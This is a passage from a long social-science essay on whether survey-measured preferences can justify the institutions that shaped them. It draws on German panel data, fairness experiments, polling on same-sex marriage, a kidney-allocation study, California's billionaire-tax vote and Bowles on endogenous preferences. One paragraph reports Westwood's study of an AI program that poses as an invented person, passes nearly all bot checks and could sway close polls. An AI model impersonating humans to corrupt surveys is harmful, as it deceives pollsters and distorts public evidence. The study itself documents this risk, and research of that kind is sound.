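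People had also largely stopped changing their minds. Between 2002 and 2017 the gap over unemployment narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only half a point among those who answered all three times. Nearly all of the later convergence therefore came from younger people replacing older ones. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that few adults change their views permanently, and suggests that the 1990s were the exception, when a new economic system gave easterners an unusual reason to reconsider. West Germans moved towards the state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017, so easterners were not simply adopting the old western position.

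Even cohort replacement may not close the gap between East and West Germans. Among about 870 Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with at least one parent who had lived in East Germany were more likely to want the state to provide for families and for the old. The differences on the other three questions were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference once the parents' origin was taken into account, and the parents' own answers predicted their children's. Svallfors (2010) used a different survey and found no gap among younger Germans, so parents may pass on these preferences only weakly or only on some questions. Where they do pass them on, institutions can affect the opinions of people who never lived under them.

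### Dividing other people's money

An easterner may want the state to provide pensions because she cares more about equality, or because she expects private insurers to cheat her. Researchers can separate values from beliefs by giving people from different countries the same decision and the same facts.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, did this with 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. They hired workers online to do small tasks, matched them in pairs, and provisionally assigned six dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. A "spectator" from the United States or Norway then decided whether to move any of the money. Spectators had nothing to gain, and they did not know the workers' nationality. The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three situations:

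- A lottery had decided who got the six dollars.
- The worker who performed better had got the six dollars.
- A lottery had decided, and every dollar given to the loser would cost the winner two.

The researchers measured the inequality a spectator left in place by dividing the difference between the two final payments by their total. For two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Leaving the payments at six dollars and nothing scores 1, changing them to four and two scores 0.33, and an equal split scores 0.

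Americans left an average inequality of 0.43, and Norwegians left 0.24. Nationality mattered more than politics. In both countries conservatives accepted more inequality than other people did, but Americans who were not conservative (0.40) still accepted more than Norwegian conservatives (0.32). Different beliefs about the economy can't explain the gap between the countries, because everyone knew why one worker had the money and what it would cost to move it.

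The reason for the inequality made a large difference in both countries. When performance rather than a lottery decided who earned more, average inequality rose by 0.20 among Americans and 0.15 among Norwegians. Making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.01 and 0.05, and neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

They then used the choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. *Egalitarians* think the workers should get the same whatever the reason for the difference. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. *Libertarians*, as the experiment defines them, accept both.

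| Share of spectators | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other | 17.8% | 8.1% |

A spectator who splits the money equally even though one worker did better counts as an egalitarian, and one who lets a lottery winner keep everything counts as a libertarian. Meritocrats are harder to identify because each spectator faced only one situation. The researchers took the share of spectators who gave more to the better performer and subtracted the share who gave more to the lottery winner. The difference is the share who think inequality is justified when it comes from performance but not when it comes from luck.

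These figures contradict the common idea that Americans are more meritocratic than Norwegians. The difference in the proportion of meritocrats is small enough to be chance. The proportion of people who let a winner keep what luck gave him is twice as high in the United States, while the proportion who split the money equally even when one worker did worse is twice as high in Norway. When a lottery decided the winner, most spectators in both countries still split the money equally, 54% of Americans and 78% of Norwegians. The national averages differ largely because the dissenting minorities differ in size.

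The choices don't prove that spectators hold the beliefs these labels describe. A spectator who leaves six dollars with a lottery winner may believe in property rights, but may also just be reluctant to interfere between strangers. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that most people hold intermediate positions rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. It also found that high stakes did not significantly change the views it measured, which makes it less likely that spectators were careless because the sums were small.

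How people divide six dollars seems to be related to their views on taxes, though the two decisions are very different. Almås and colleagues also asked spectators whether society should aim to equalise incomes. Those who left more inequality in the experiment were more opposed, and the relationship was equally strong in both countries. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, used similar games in the United States and five European countries, and found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed widely in their support for taxes and transfers.

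The finding that people care so little about cost is more doubtful. It agrees with what Stantcheva found about fairness and tax, but the experiment tests only one kind of cost. Money was lost as it passed between two people who had already done their work, whereas opponents of high taxes usually worry that people will work less in future. The libertarians also lower the average response to cost, because they would leave the money with the winner even if moving it were free. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choices of American business students were about ten times as sensitive to cost as those of representative samples. If many future executives think like this, the people who shape economic policy may weigh fairness and cost quite differently from the public.

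### The same choice in sixty countries

Norway and the United States are both rich Western democracies, but *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) put the same kind of choice to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. People again cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of reducing it. People in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

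The meritocratic view is most common in the West. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same data, reports that meritocrats are a fairly small group in China, India and many poorer countries. Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats, with a correlation of 0.62. People in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, accepted less inequality than people elsewhere when a lottery decided who got the money, but more when performance decided it.

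Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that the libertarian view was most common in China and India. Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and the Chinese left the most. The Chinese result fits poorly with the conclusion, drawn from Germany, that communism makes people want equality. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, thinks living under communism may have made the Chinese more accepting of inequality, though he admits this is speculation.

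The German and Chinese findings may be compatible, because the German panel asked what the state should provide, while the Chinese experiment tested sharing between individuals. In laboratory games that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln describe, East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans towards anonymous partners. A person can expect a lot from the government and still feel little obligation to a stranger. Researchers who measure only one of these attitudes may therefore misjudge how a political system has affected people's values.

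Spectators in different countries may also have understood the lottery differently. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this may see a lottery win as deserved. If so, the experiment did not hold beliefs constant.

### Two societies that confirm their own choices

Meritocrats need to know where incomes come from to judge whether a tax is fair. Harrs and Sterba found that believing that merit determines income strongly predicts meritocrats' views on policy, but predicts other people's less well. So two countries full of meritocrats could, in principle, want very different taxes because they believe different things about the economy.

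In *Fairness and Redistribution*, Alesina and Angeletos (2005) showed that voters in both countries could be right about the source of inequality where they live. In their model, voters want to reduce income differences that come from luck but not those that come from talent and effort. Where taxes are low, people gain more from working hard, so those who do earn much more than others, and most inequality comes from effort. Voters see that the inequality is largely deserved and keep taxes low. Where taxes are high, people have less reason to work hard, so luck accounts for more of the remaining inequality, and voters see good reason to keep taxes high.

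Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that luck and effort are unrelated. The variance of incomes, a standard measure of how widely they are spread, is then the variance due to luck plus the variance due to effort. Let luck contribute 1 at any tax rate, and let effort contribute 4(1 − t)² at a tax rate of t. The term 1 − t is the share of extra income that people keep. If differences due to effort shrink in proportion to that share, their variance shrinks with its square. The part of income inequality that luck explains is

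1 / (1 + 4(1 − t)²)

Now suppose voters choose between a 25% tax and a 60% tax, and want the higher one if luck explains more than half of income differences.

- At 25%, effort contributes 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, so luck explains 1 / 3.25, or 31%. Voters keep the low tax.
- At 60%, effort contributes 4 × 0.4² = 0.64, so luck explains 1 / 1.64, or 61%. Voters keep the high tax.

The two societies have the same values and correct beliefs, yet people in each would consider the other's tax unfair if it were applied at home. A country could become either one, depending on its history. If a war raised the tax from 25% to 60% for long enough that people worked less, voters would afterwards see that luck caused most of the inequality in their economy and decide to keep the tax. An opinion poll would show a large rise in support for redistribution, even though nobody's idea of fairness had changed.

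Both societies can last only if taxes affect effort strongly enough. If effort contributed 4(1 − t) instead, its contribution would fall less steeply as taxes rose, and luck would explain 25% of inequality at the low tax and 38% at the high one. Both figures are below half, so voters in both societies would choose the low tax, and the high-tax society could not last.

The experiments support one of the model's assumptions and count against another. Meritocrats are the largest group in both the United States and Norway, so beliefs about luck could sway many voters in each country. But the model gives everyone the same idea of fairness, while the two countries have different numbers of egalitarians and libertarians, whose views don't depend on how much inequality comes from luck. Across the 60 countries, Almås and colleagues found that fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality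 both help to explain how much governments redistribute. They also found that people worldwide generally believe that luck matters more than merit. If voters applied the rule in the example, we would expect high taxes in more countries than have them.

### What people believe about mobility

Voters in the model see their economy accurately, but real voters often don't. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso asked people in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden how likely a child born into a poor family is to move up. Americans were more optimistic than Europeans. They tended to overestimate the actual chances, while Europeans tended to underestimate them.

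Some respondents, chosen at random, then received pessimistic information about mobility. Support for redistribution rose among those on the left, mostly for policies meant to equalise opportunity. It did not rise among those on the right, perhaps because they saw the government as part of the problem. Beliefs about mobility can therefore affect policy preferences, but perhaps only among people who trust the state to do something useful about it.

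False beliefs about mobility can also be self-serving. Almås and colleagues suggest that people may adopt views that make them feel better about their own position. Such false beliefs are easy to hold on to, since a successful person can find plenty of evidence that he worked hard.

### Views that cross borders

Migrants offer another way to separate a country's culture from its present institutions. A Swede and an American who settle in Spain face the same taxes and public services. If they still disagree about redistribution in the way that people in Sweden and the United States do, Spanish institutions can't be the reason. *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2011) compared immigrants in European countries in this way. Immigrants from countries where most people favour redistribution favoured it more than other immigrants did. This difference was about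 as large as the one associated with household income, and it persisted among immigrants' children.

People who emigrate are not typical of their countries. If they tend to disagree with those who stay, Luttmer and Singhal's result is stronger evidence. It would be weaker if migrants chose countries whose policies they already liked, though the study compared people who had ended up in the same place. The second generation is especially informative because its members did not choose to move and grew up under the new country's institutions. Like young Germans with eastern parents, they seem to have learned part of their politics from their families.

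The researchers who ran the fairness experiments later studied how early such learning might begin. Science Norway reports that they had adults in China and Norway divide a reward between two children, some as young as five. Chinese adults accepted almost as much inequality due to luck between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none. Children in the two countries may therefore encounter different ideas of fairness well before they learn about taxes.

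However, inherited opinions do not show that culture comes before institutions. An immigrant's parents formed their views under the taxes and schools of the country they left, so the culture they passed on may be a lasting effect of those institutions. This appears to be true of the children of East Germans.

### Which came first

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence that institutions can change ideas of fairness. In an American trial that Almås and colleagues review, researchers assigned some three- and four-year-olds at random to full-time preschool. More than two years after the programme ended, these children were more egalitarian than a control group. In Kenya, by contrast, a programme that improved young women's results at school may have made them more meritocratic. Other research links the experience of unemployment to less willingness to respect what others have earned.

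Ideas of fairness also change within a country as children grow up. Most Norwegian fifth graders are egalitarians, but from the seventh grade onwards most are meritocrats. Grades and competitive sport may teach children meritocracy, or children may come to it as their brains mature. Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying Norwegian children alone, since they all go through school as they grow older.

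It is harder to test whether culture causes institutions, because researchers cannot change a country's culture and observe what taxes it then adopts. Meritocratic views are correlated with national income, but the causation could run in either direction. People in a country that rewards performance may come to think such rewards fair because they want to believe that their world is just. Or people who already admire performance may vote for schools and markets that reward it, and grow richer as a result. The two processes could also reinforce each other, as taxes and effort do in Alesina and Angeletos's model, which explains how a difference between countries lasts but not how it began.

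Part of the difference in taxes may have little to do with what people want. It may instead come from electoral systems, an argument that Almås and colleagues mention. Under proportional representation, a small party that represents the poor can hold the balance of power, whereas in the American two-party system it wins almost nothing. On this account, Norway and the United States could have ended up with different welfare states even if their voters had once agreed about fairness. Living under those welfare states for generations might then have produced the disagreement now seen in the experiments.

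## How much of a survey answer comes from the question and the moment?

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that survey respondents already have opinions to report, though pollsters usually write as if they do. His paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) compared interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

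Converse concluded that many people have no settled attitude to many political questions and answer more or less at random. His best example was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted their answers in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Random answering would explain why they didn't, since people who answer at random have no view to change.

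John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They thought most people hold many considerations on an issue, some on each side, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. A woman asked about public services may think of her mother's hospital ward one month and her tax bill the next, though she cares about both. When Zaller and Feldman asked people what they were thinking about as they answered, many gave reasons on both sides, and those people were more likely to change their answers in a second interview.

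Two interviews are too few to tell these accounts apart. Suppose that 30% of people have settled views and the other 70% toss a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers will change their answer, which is 35% of the sample and matches Converse's seven in 20. Suppose instead that each person leans toward one side and gives that answer 77% of the time. The chance that a person's two answers differ is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% again.

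If an interviewer could ask people the same question ten times, Converse's account implies that each person would either give the same answer every time or split their answers about evenly. On Zaller and Feldman's account, many people would give one answer seven or eight times, and the interviewer could change the split by mentioning hospitals or taxes first. Christopher Achen raised a third possibility in 1975, that people may have firm views but interpret a vague question differently each time they hear it.

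Which account is right affects how far a survey can serve as moral evidence. In the coin-tossing example, people with no view add 35 points to each side, so a result of 55% to 45% means the minority with settled views splits 20 to 10. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the same result reflects what all respondents had in mind that week. That is closer to a public judgment, but it depends on the news and on the rest of the questionnaire.

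### Support for same-sex marriage in four polls

The 65% figure for May 2026 comes from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), whose interviewers asked whether the law should recognise the marriages of same-sex couples "as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages". In late June, YouGov (2026), which polls for The Economist, found that only 54% thought same-sex marriage should be legal.

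Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap persists. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that polls for The Economist have regularly produced lower figures than other companies' polls, with support between 51% and 55% from December 2025 to July 2026. The 51% comes from a late-May poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026). Days later, YouGov's *LGBTQ+ Issues and Pride Month* (2026) put support at 62%.

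| Interviews in 2026 | Question | For | Against | Unsure | For, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 May, telephone | Should the law recognise these marriages as valid? | 65% | 32% | 3% | 67% |
| 22–26 May, web | Should same-sex marriage be legal? | 51% | 34% | 15% | 60% |
| 29 May–1 June, web | Do you support or oppose allowing same-sex couples to marry? | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
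| 26–29 June, web | Should same-sex marriage be legal? | 54% | 33% | about 13% | 62% |

Opposition was almost identical in the telephone poll and the June web poll, so nearly all of the 11-point gap in support reflects a difference in how many people were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is five points. The web poll offers "not sure" as an option, while the telephone question offers only two answers, and a person with no firm view may find it easier to say yes to an interviewer than to admit having no opinion. But the two companies also reach different people. Gallup dials random telephone numbers, while YouGov surveys citizens who have signed up to answer surveys for payment.

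Both polls used the same web panel, so the jump from 51% to 62% can't be due to the telephone or to how the company recruits. But the wording was different, and respondents in the 62% poll could choose between strong and moderate support. They had also already said whether they knew anyone gay and how accepting they were of gay people. Any of these, or differences between the two samples, might have raised the figure.

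Earlier telephone polls suggest that a single word matters less. In 2006 Gallup asked half its sample about marriages between "same-sex couples" and the other half about marriages between "homosexuals". Support was 42% and 39%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Question order may matter more. In May 2004, when the question followed others about gay rights, 42% favoured recognising such marriages, compared with 33% in March and 32% in July, when it did not. But these were separate polls, and the gap did not appear consistently in 2005.

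None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the polls differ in several ways. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of one sample. YouGov did this with questions on gender-affirming care, meaning medical treatment that helps transgender people live as the gender they identify with. Asked about banning it for minors, 43% supported a ban and 38% opposed one. Asked about allowing it, 27% were in favour and 53% against. A campaigner could truthfully report either that most Americans oppose allowing the treatment or that fewer than half want to ban it.

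A general dislike of the word "ban" doesn't explain this, because the word made respondents less permissive when they were asked about the same treatment for adults. In that case, 53% supported allowing it, but only 43% opposed banning it. Wording made less difference on a question where most people agreed. The Economist/YouGov asked half of its respondents whether politicians should be allowed to trade individual stocks in office, and 76% said no. It asked the other half whether politicians should be banned from doing so, and 71% said yes.

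The best-known wording experiment has run in the General Social Survey since the 1980s. Interviewers ask some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the early years, about a quarter said too little was spent on welfare, while nearly two-thirds said so about assistance to the poor. If respondents answered at random, as in Converse's account, the wording would not matter, so that account can't explain a gap this large. Zaller and Feldman's account can, if "welfare" makes people think of waste and "the poor" makes them think of need. But respondents may also be answering two different questions, since a person can consistently want more help for poor people and dislike the government programmes that Americans call welfare.

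### Choosing between kidney patients

Few people think much about public housing between elections, so policy questions may make the public look more fickle than it is on clear moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make a life-and-death choice repeatedly over a period of days. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should have priority for the only available kidney. They read eight facts about each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

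Participants made 60 such choices in a session and came back for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients between left and right. In two of the six pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

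Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. They were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out, so the wider public may answer less consistently.

For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose most often and counted how often they chose the other one. Someone who chose patient A in five of six showings chose the other patient 17% of the time. The average rate ranged from about 6% to 20%, and people changed their answers more on pairs with more trade-offs. A participant who makes their less frequent choice one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of giving different answers on any two showings (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), close to the rate that Converse found on policy questions.

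Participants changed their answers more often on pairs that were difficult by their own standards, as the researchers judged from their other answers. Those who took more of the facts into account also changed more often, and those who spent longer on their choices were slightly less consistent. These patterns are better explained by participants weighing competing considerations than by random answering. Participants also disagreed more with one another on the pairs where their own answers changed more often, so a narrow majority on a hard case is weak evidence both because people are divided and because their individual answers are less stable.

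Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of view from noise. A participant who decides between sessions that past crimes should not count against a patient has changed her view, but one who picks the same patient because she is tired and overlooks the line about crimes has not. The researchers argue that the reason an answer changed should determine whether an AI system trained on such choices follows the earlier answer, the later one or neither.

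To look for changed views, the researchers fitted a formula to each participant's 60 answers in each session, estimating how much weight the participant gave to each fact. They then applied the formulas from two sessions to the same 10,000 invented pairs and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. If two formulas agree on 85% of pairs, and chance would produce 50% agreement, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Formulas from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

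The researchers then divided the 404 participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 were stable in both their answers to the repeated pairs and their formulas, and 153 were unstable in both. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable formulas, and 55 had unstable answers but stable formulas. Dividing at the median makes half the sample "unstable" on each measure by definition, so we can't tell from these numbers how common instability is. The people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 55 kept weighing many facts in much the same way, while the 153 who were unstable on both measures gave them quite different weights from one session to the next.

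A participant who relies on fewer facts in the fourth session may be bored, or he may have worked out after 200 choices that years of life gained matter most to him. His choices would look the same either way. Changes in the estimated weights are also ambiguous. Eight weights can't be estimated reliably from sixty erratic answers, so a careless participant with constant values can appear to hold new values in each session.

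The order of a person's answers can help show whether their view has changed. Someone who chooses A four times and then B four times has probably changed their view, while someone who alternates probably has not. Kiley and Vaisey used the same logic when they checked whether a changed answer lasted into a third interview. But a lasting change can come from fatigue as well as from reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons along with their choices, though they asked only participants who finished all five sessions to describe how they had decided. Their study also lasted only days and used imaginary patients, so it can't show how much moral views change over years.

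### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians cast a binding vote on a question that pollsters had been asking them for months. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. In mid-September, 52% of likely voters said they would vote for it, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026). By late October, a Public Policy Institute of California poll found 46% in support and 52% opposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Support dwindles for wealth tax, voter ID ballot measures, new poll shows*.

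A series of polls from the University of California, Berkeley shows the same decline. The Los Angeles Times' *Tax the rich?* reports 48% support in early August and 45% in mid-September, when 13% were undecided. By late October support had fallen to 42%, and opposition had risen from 41% to 50%. In the election 52% voted no, according to a WFTV report from before the count was certified. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. Yet they indefinitely extended a higher income tax on people who earn more than about $371,000 a year.

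Voters may have learned something about the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom and other opponents argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. A Stanford University study, as described by CBS News, estimated that the tax would probably raise about $30 billion, not the $100 billion that supporters promised, and that billionaires who had already left held 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. As in Stantcheva's formula, a voter who came to believe this could turn against the tax without caring any less about inequality. The vote to keep the income tax suggests that people were judging the particular proposal. Mark DiCamillo, who directs the Berkeley poll, thinks voters accept California's progressive income tax but are wary of a new tax on assets.

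Alternatively, money may have persuaded voters. Opponents had raised nearly $368 million by late October, against $36 million for supporters, according to the Los Angeles Times, and support fell as they spent it. The income tax attracted far less attention, so its success is equally consistent with this explanation. In Washington and Colorado, where campaigns spent much less, voters backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. The facts were also still in dispute, since the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported Proposition 40. Many voters didn't know that opponents of Proposition 40 had designed Proposition 42 to defeat it, and those who knew were much more likely to oppose Proposition 42.

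The campaign may have changed few minds. About 48% voted for Proposition 40, the same share that supported it in Berkeley's August poll. The result would have been the same if all the August supporters had voted yes and everyone undecided had voted no. Support was 42% in October, which is evidence against this explanation, although some of those who wavered may have returned.

Learning is also hard to separate in principle from persuasion by paid advertising, because an expensive advertisement can be accurate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to interview the same voters several times and ask what they believed about revenue and departures. Even then, some voters may have followed people they trusted without assessing the arguments, since prominent Democrats and some unions opposed the tax.

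### Honest answers and comparable ones

Respondents may also have a clear view and hide it. In a *list experiment*, researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive statement. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any individual thinks of the sensitive one. If the average count is 2.10 for the short list and 2.45 for the long one, about 35% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

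Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson (2017) used this method with an online sample and found considerable hidden hostility to gay people. About 16% objected to having an openly gay manager when asked directly, compared with an estimated 27% under the list method. Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk (2016) applied it to same-sex marriage itself in a large national survey and found no sign that direct questions overstated support. A second experiment, on laws against discrimination at work, found no overall bias either.

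These results may differ partly because they cover different topics. People can sincerely support same-sex marriage and still feel uneasy about having a gay boss. The samples also differed, and list experiments are imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 12 points, so a few points of dishonesty would go unnoticed. The best direct evidence suggests that people mostly tell pollsters the truth about same-sex marriage. But that evidence dates from when support was rising, and the pressure to give one answer or the other may have changed since.

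Survey answers are also hard to compare between countries because people may use the same answers to mean different things. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address their concerns. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Respondents then used the same scale to rate imaginary people in short stories, known as *anchoring vignettes*. Many Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a character who had none and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared respondents' answers about themselves with their ratings of the characters, Mexicans turned out to have more say.

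The same problem could affect questions about how much the state should do for the poor, since a Norwegian and an American may mean different amounts of help by "a lot". Vignettes can correct for this only if people everywhere understand the stories the same way and judge the characters by the standard they apply to themselves. That is harder to ensure for moral questions, because people who disagree about whether an act is wrong may also picture it differently.

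Online pollsters now have to check that respondents are human. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI program that answers surveys while posing as an invented person, and it passed 99.8% of the checks for inattentive people and bots. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. His study shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens, and those polls were very close. If 52 programs had joined the 1,606 people in the June marriage poll and all opposed same-sex marriage, support would have fallen only from 54% to about 52%. Panels that pay volunteers to answer online are the most vulnerable to such programs.

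### What surveys measure well

The exact level of support for a policy is one of the less reliable things a survey measures. Changes in support are easier to measure if the pollster keeps the method the same, because anything in the method that raises or lowers the answers should do so every time. In 1996, 27% of respondents supported same-sex marriage when asked about "homosexuals". The wording later changed, but that made a difference of about three points in 2006, and question order made a difference of perhaps ten. Each effect is much smaller than the 38-point rise to 65%.

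Differences between groups in the same poll are also fairly dependable. In May 2026, Gallup found that 78% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. The question's wording can't account for that 26-point gap unless it affects the young and the old very differently. Large majorities, such as the one against politicians trading stocks, also tend to remain when the question is reworded.

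Researchers can learn more about individuals by asking several questions on a topic and averaging the answers. Suppose answers to any two similar questions correlate at 0.4, and the rest is unrelated noise. The average of ten answers would then correlate at (10 × 0.4) / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87, with the average of another ten. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) averaged answers in American election surveys this way, and found that people's views on broad issues such as economic policy were much more stable than their answers to single questions. Much of the instability that Converse took for missing attitudes was therefore probably noise in the individual answers. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the questions share, so ten questions about "welfare" would still make Americans look less generous than ten about "the poor".

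## Can preferences justify the institutions that shaped them?

A survey could avoid every problem of wording and sampling and still reveal little about which institutions are better. Suppose that most Norwegians sincerely approve of high taxes and most Americans of low ones. Each country would seem to have the taxes that suit it. But if living under those taxes helped to produce the approval, anyone who cites the approval in their defence is arguing in a circle. The argument can be set out in four steps:

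1. Institutions shape what the people living under them want, often in the institutions' favour.
2. A survey of those people therefore records preferences that the institutions helped to produce.
3. Approval is evidence that an institution is better than an alternative only if people would be less likely to approve of it if it were worse.
4. So where an institution tends to win approval whether or not it is better, approval by those who live under it is weak evidence that it is better.

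A hypothetical example shows how weak majority approval can be as evidence that a country's institutions are better than the available alternative. Suppose 100 countries have better institutions and 100 have worse ones, and a majority approves in 90 of the first group and 80 of the second. Of the 170 countries with majority approval, only 90, or 53%, have the better institutions, compared with 50% of all 200 countries.

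Disapproval is more informative than approval, as we would expect if people usually come to approve of the institutions they live under. Majorities disapprove in 10 of the better-run countries and 20 of the worse-run ones, so two-thirds of the countries with disapproving majorities are worse run.

### Two countries that each prefer their own system

Suppose that people in two countries rate both countries' systems out of ten, and that everyone in a country gives the same scores.

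| | Score for system A | Score for system B |
|---|---|---|
| People raised under A | 8 | 5 |
| People raised under B | 4 | 7 |

A survey in the first country favours A, and a survey in the other favours B. Combining them doesn't help, because the result depends on the size of each population. If 60 million people live under A and 40 million under B, A wins by 60% to 40%. If the populations were reversed, B would win by the same margin, although neither system had changed.

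Comparing how content each group is with what it has favours A by 8 to 7, but this assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way. The Chinese and Mexican answers about political influence show how misleading that assumption can be. Even if it holds here, people under A may be more content because A meets their needs better or because it has led them to expect less. The same four scores could arise if A is better and people under B have got used to something worse, if the reverse is true, or if the systems are equally good and everyone likes what is familiar. A larger sample would only measure those scores more precisely. To rank the systems, researchers need something that the table leaves out, such as the views of people who have lived under both, or a standard that doesn't depend on approval.

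### How markets and jobs change people

Economists have traditionally taken preferences as given and asked how well institutions satisfy them. Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that this evaluation is incoherent if the institution also affects what people want. He distinguishes a changed preference from a response to incentives. A worker who obeys because the foreman is watching may have the same preferences as before, but if he also starts to value obedience in his children, his job has probably changed his preferences.

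Some of the best evidence that Bowles reviews concerns work. Melvin Kohn and colleagues found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who made their own decisions at work also valued independence more in other parts of life, including raising children. Independent people may choose such jobs, but when Kohn's team followed the same people over time, the jobs also seemed to affect them. In Sweden, Robert Karasek studied workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

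Payment can change motives too. William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 potential blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people who had been strongly motivated to give, those offered money were much less likely to donate. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) reviewed 50 experiments and found that such effects are common, although incentives sometimes strengthen people's concern for others. Bowles notes that close supervision and deadlines seem to reduce motivation in similar ways, so the cause need not be the market.

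Markets also affect which habits are worth acquiring. A reputation for generosity is useful to a villager who deals with the same neighbours all his life, but much less so to a trader who deals with a stranger once. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) reports an experiment in which people showed less concern for others when the setting was more anonymous, and market competition reduced it further. Simply describing a situation as a market can also affect behaviour. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had people divide $10 with a partner, they offered less if the task was called an exchange and they had earned their role in a quiz. But Bowles knew of no evidence that such framing effects last once people leave the setting.

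The last route is upbringing. Children learn preferences from parents, teachers and friends, and partly just copy whatever is common. In Bowles's model, copying can keep a preference widespread even if it serves people badly. Let p be the share of people who hold the preference, α the weight that people give to its popularity rather than its benefits, and d the amount by which its holders do worse than everyone else. If popularity starts to help once half the population holds the preference, a simplified version of the model is in balance when

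α(p − ½) = (1 − α)d

If people in the model weigh popularity and benefits equally (α = ½), 80% can hold a preference that leaves them 0.3 units worse off. This share is stable if the disadvantage grows faster than the appeal of popularity as the preference spreads. So the preference of a large, stable majority may not be the one that suits its members.

Bowles admits that few of the effects he describes have enough evidence to convince a determined sceptic. Most of these studies also don't establish the first premise of the circularity argument, because they show that institutions change people, but not that people come to approve of the institutions. A Swede who stops going to meetings after his job becomes dull doesn't necessarily think that jobs should be dull. The psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people adjust their opinions to fit what they do comes closer to supporting the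 premise, since it predicts that a worker promoted to foreman will soon think like one. The German panel is more direct evidence, because easterners kept the old regime's idea of what a state should provide. But people can also react against their institutions, so researchers need to check the first premise for each institution separately.

### The fox and the grapes

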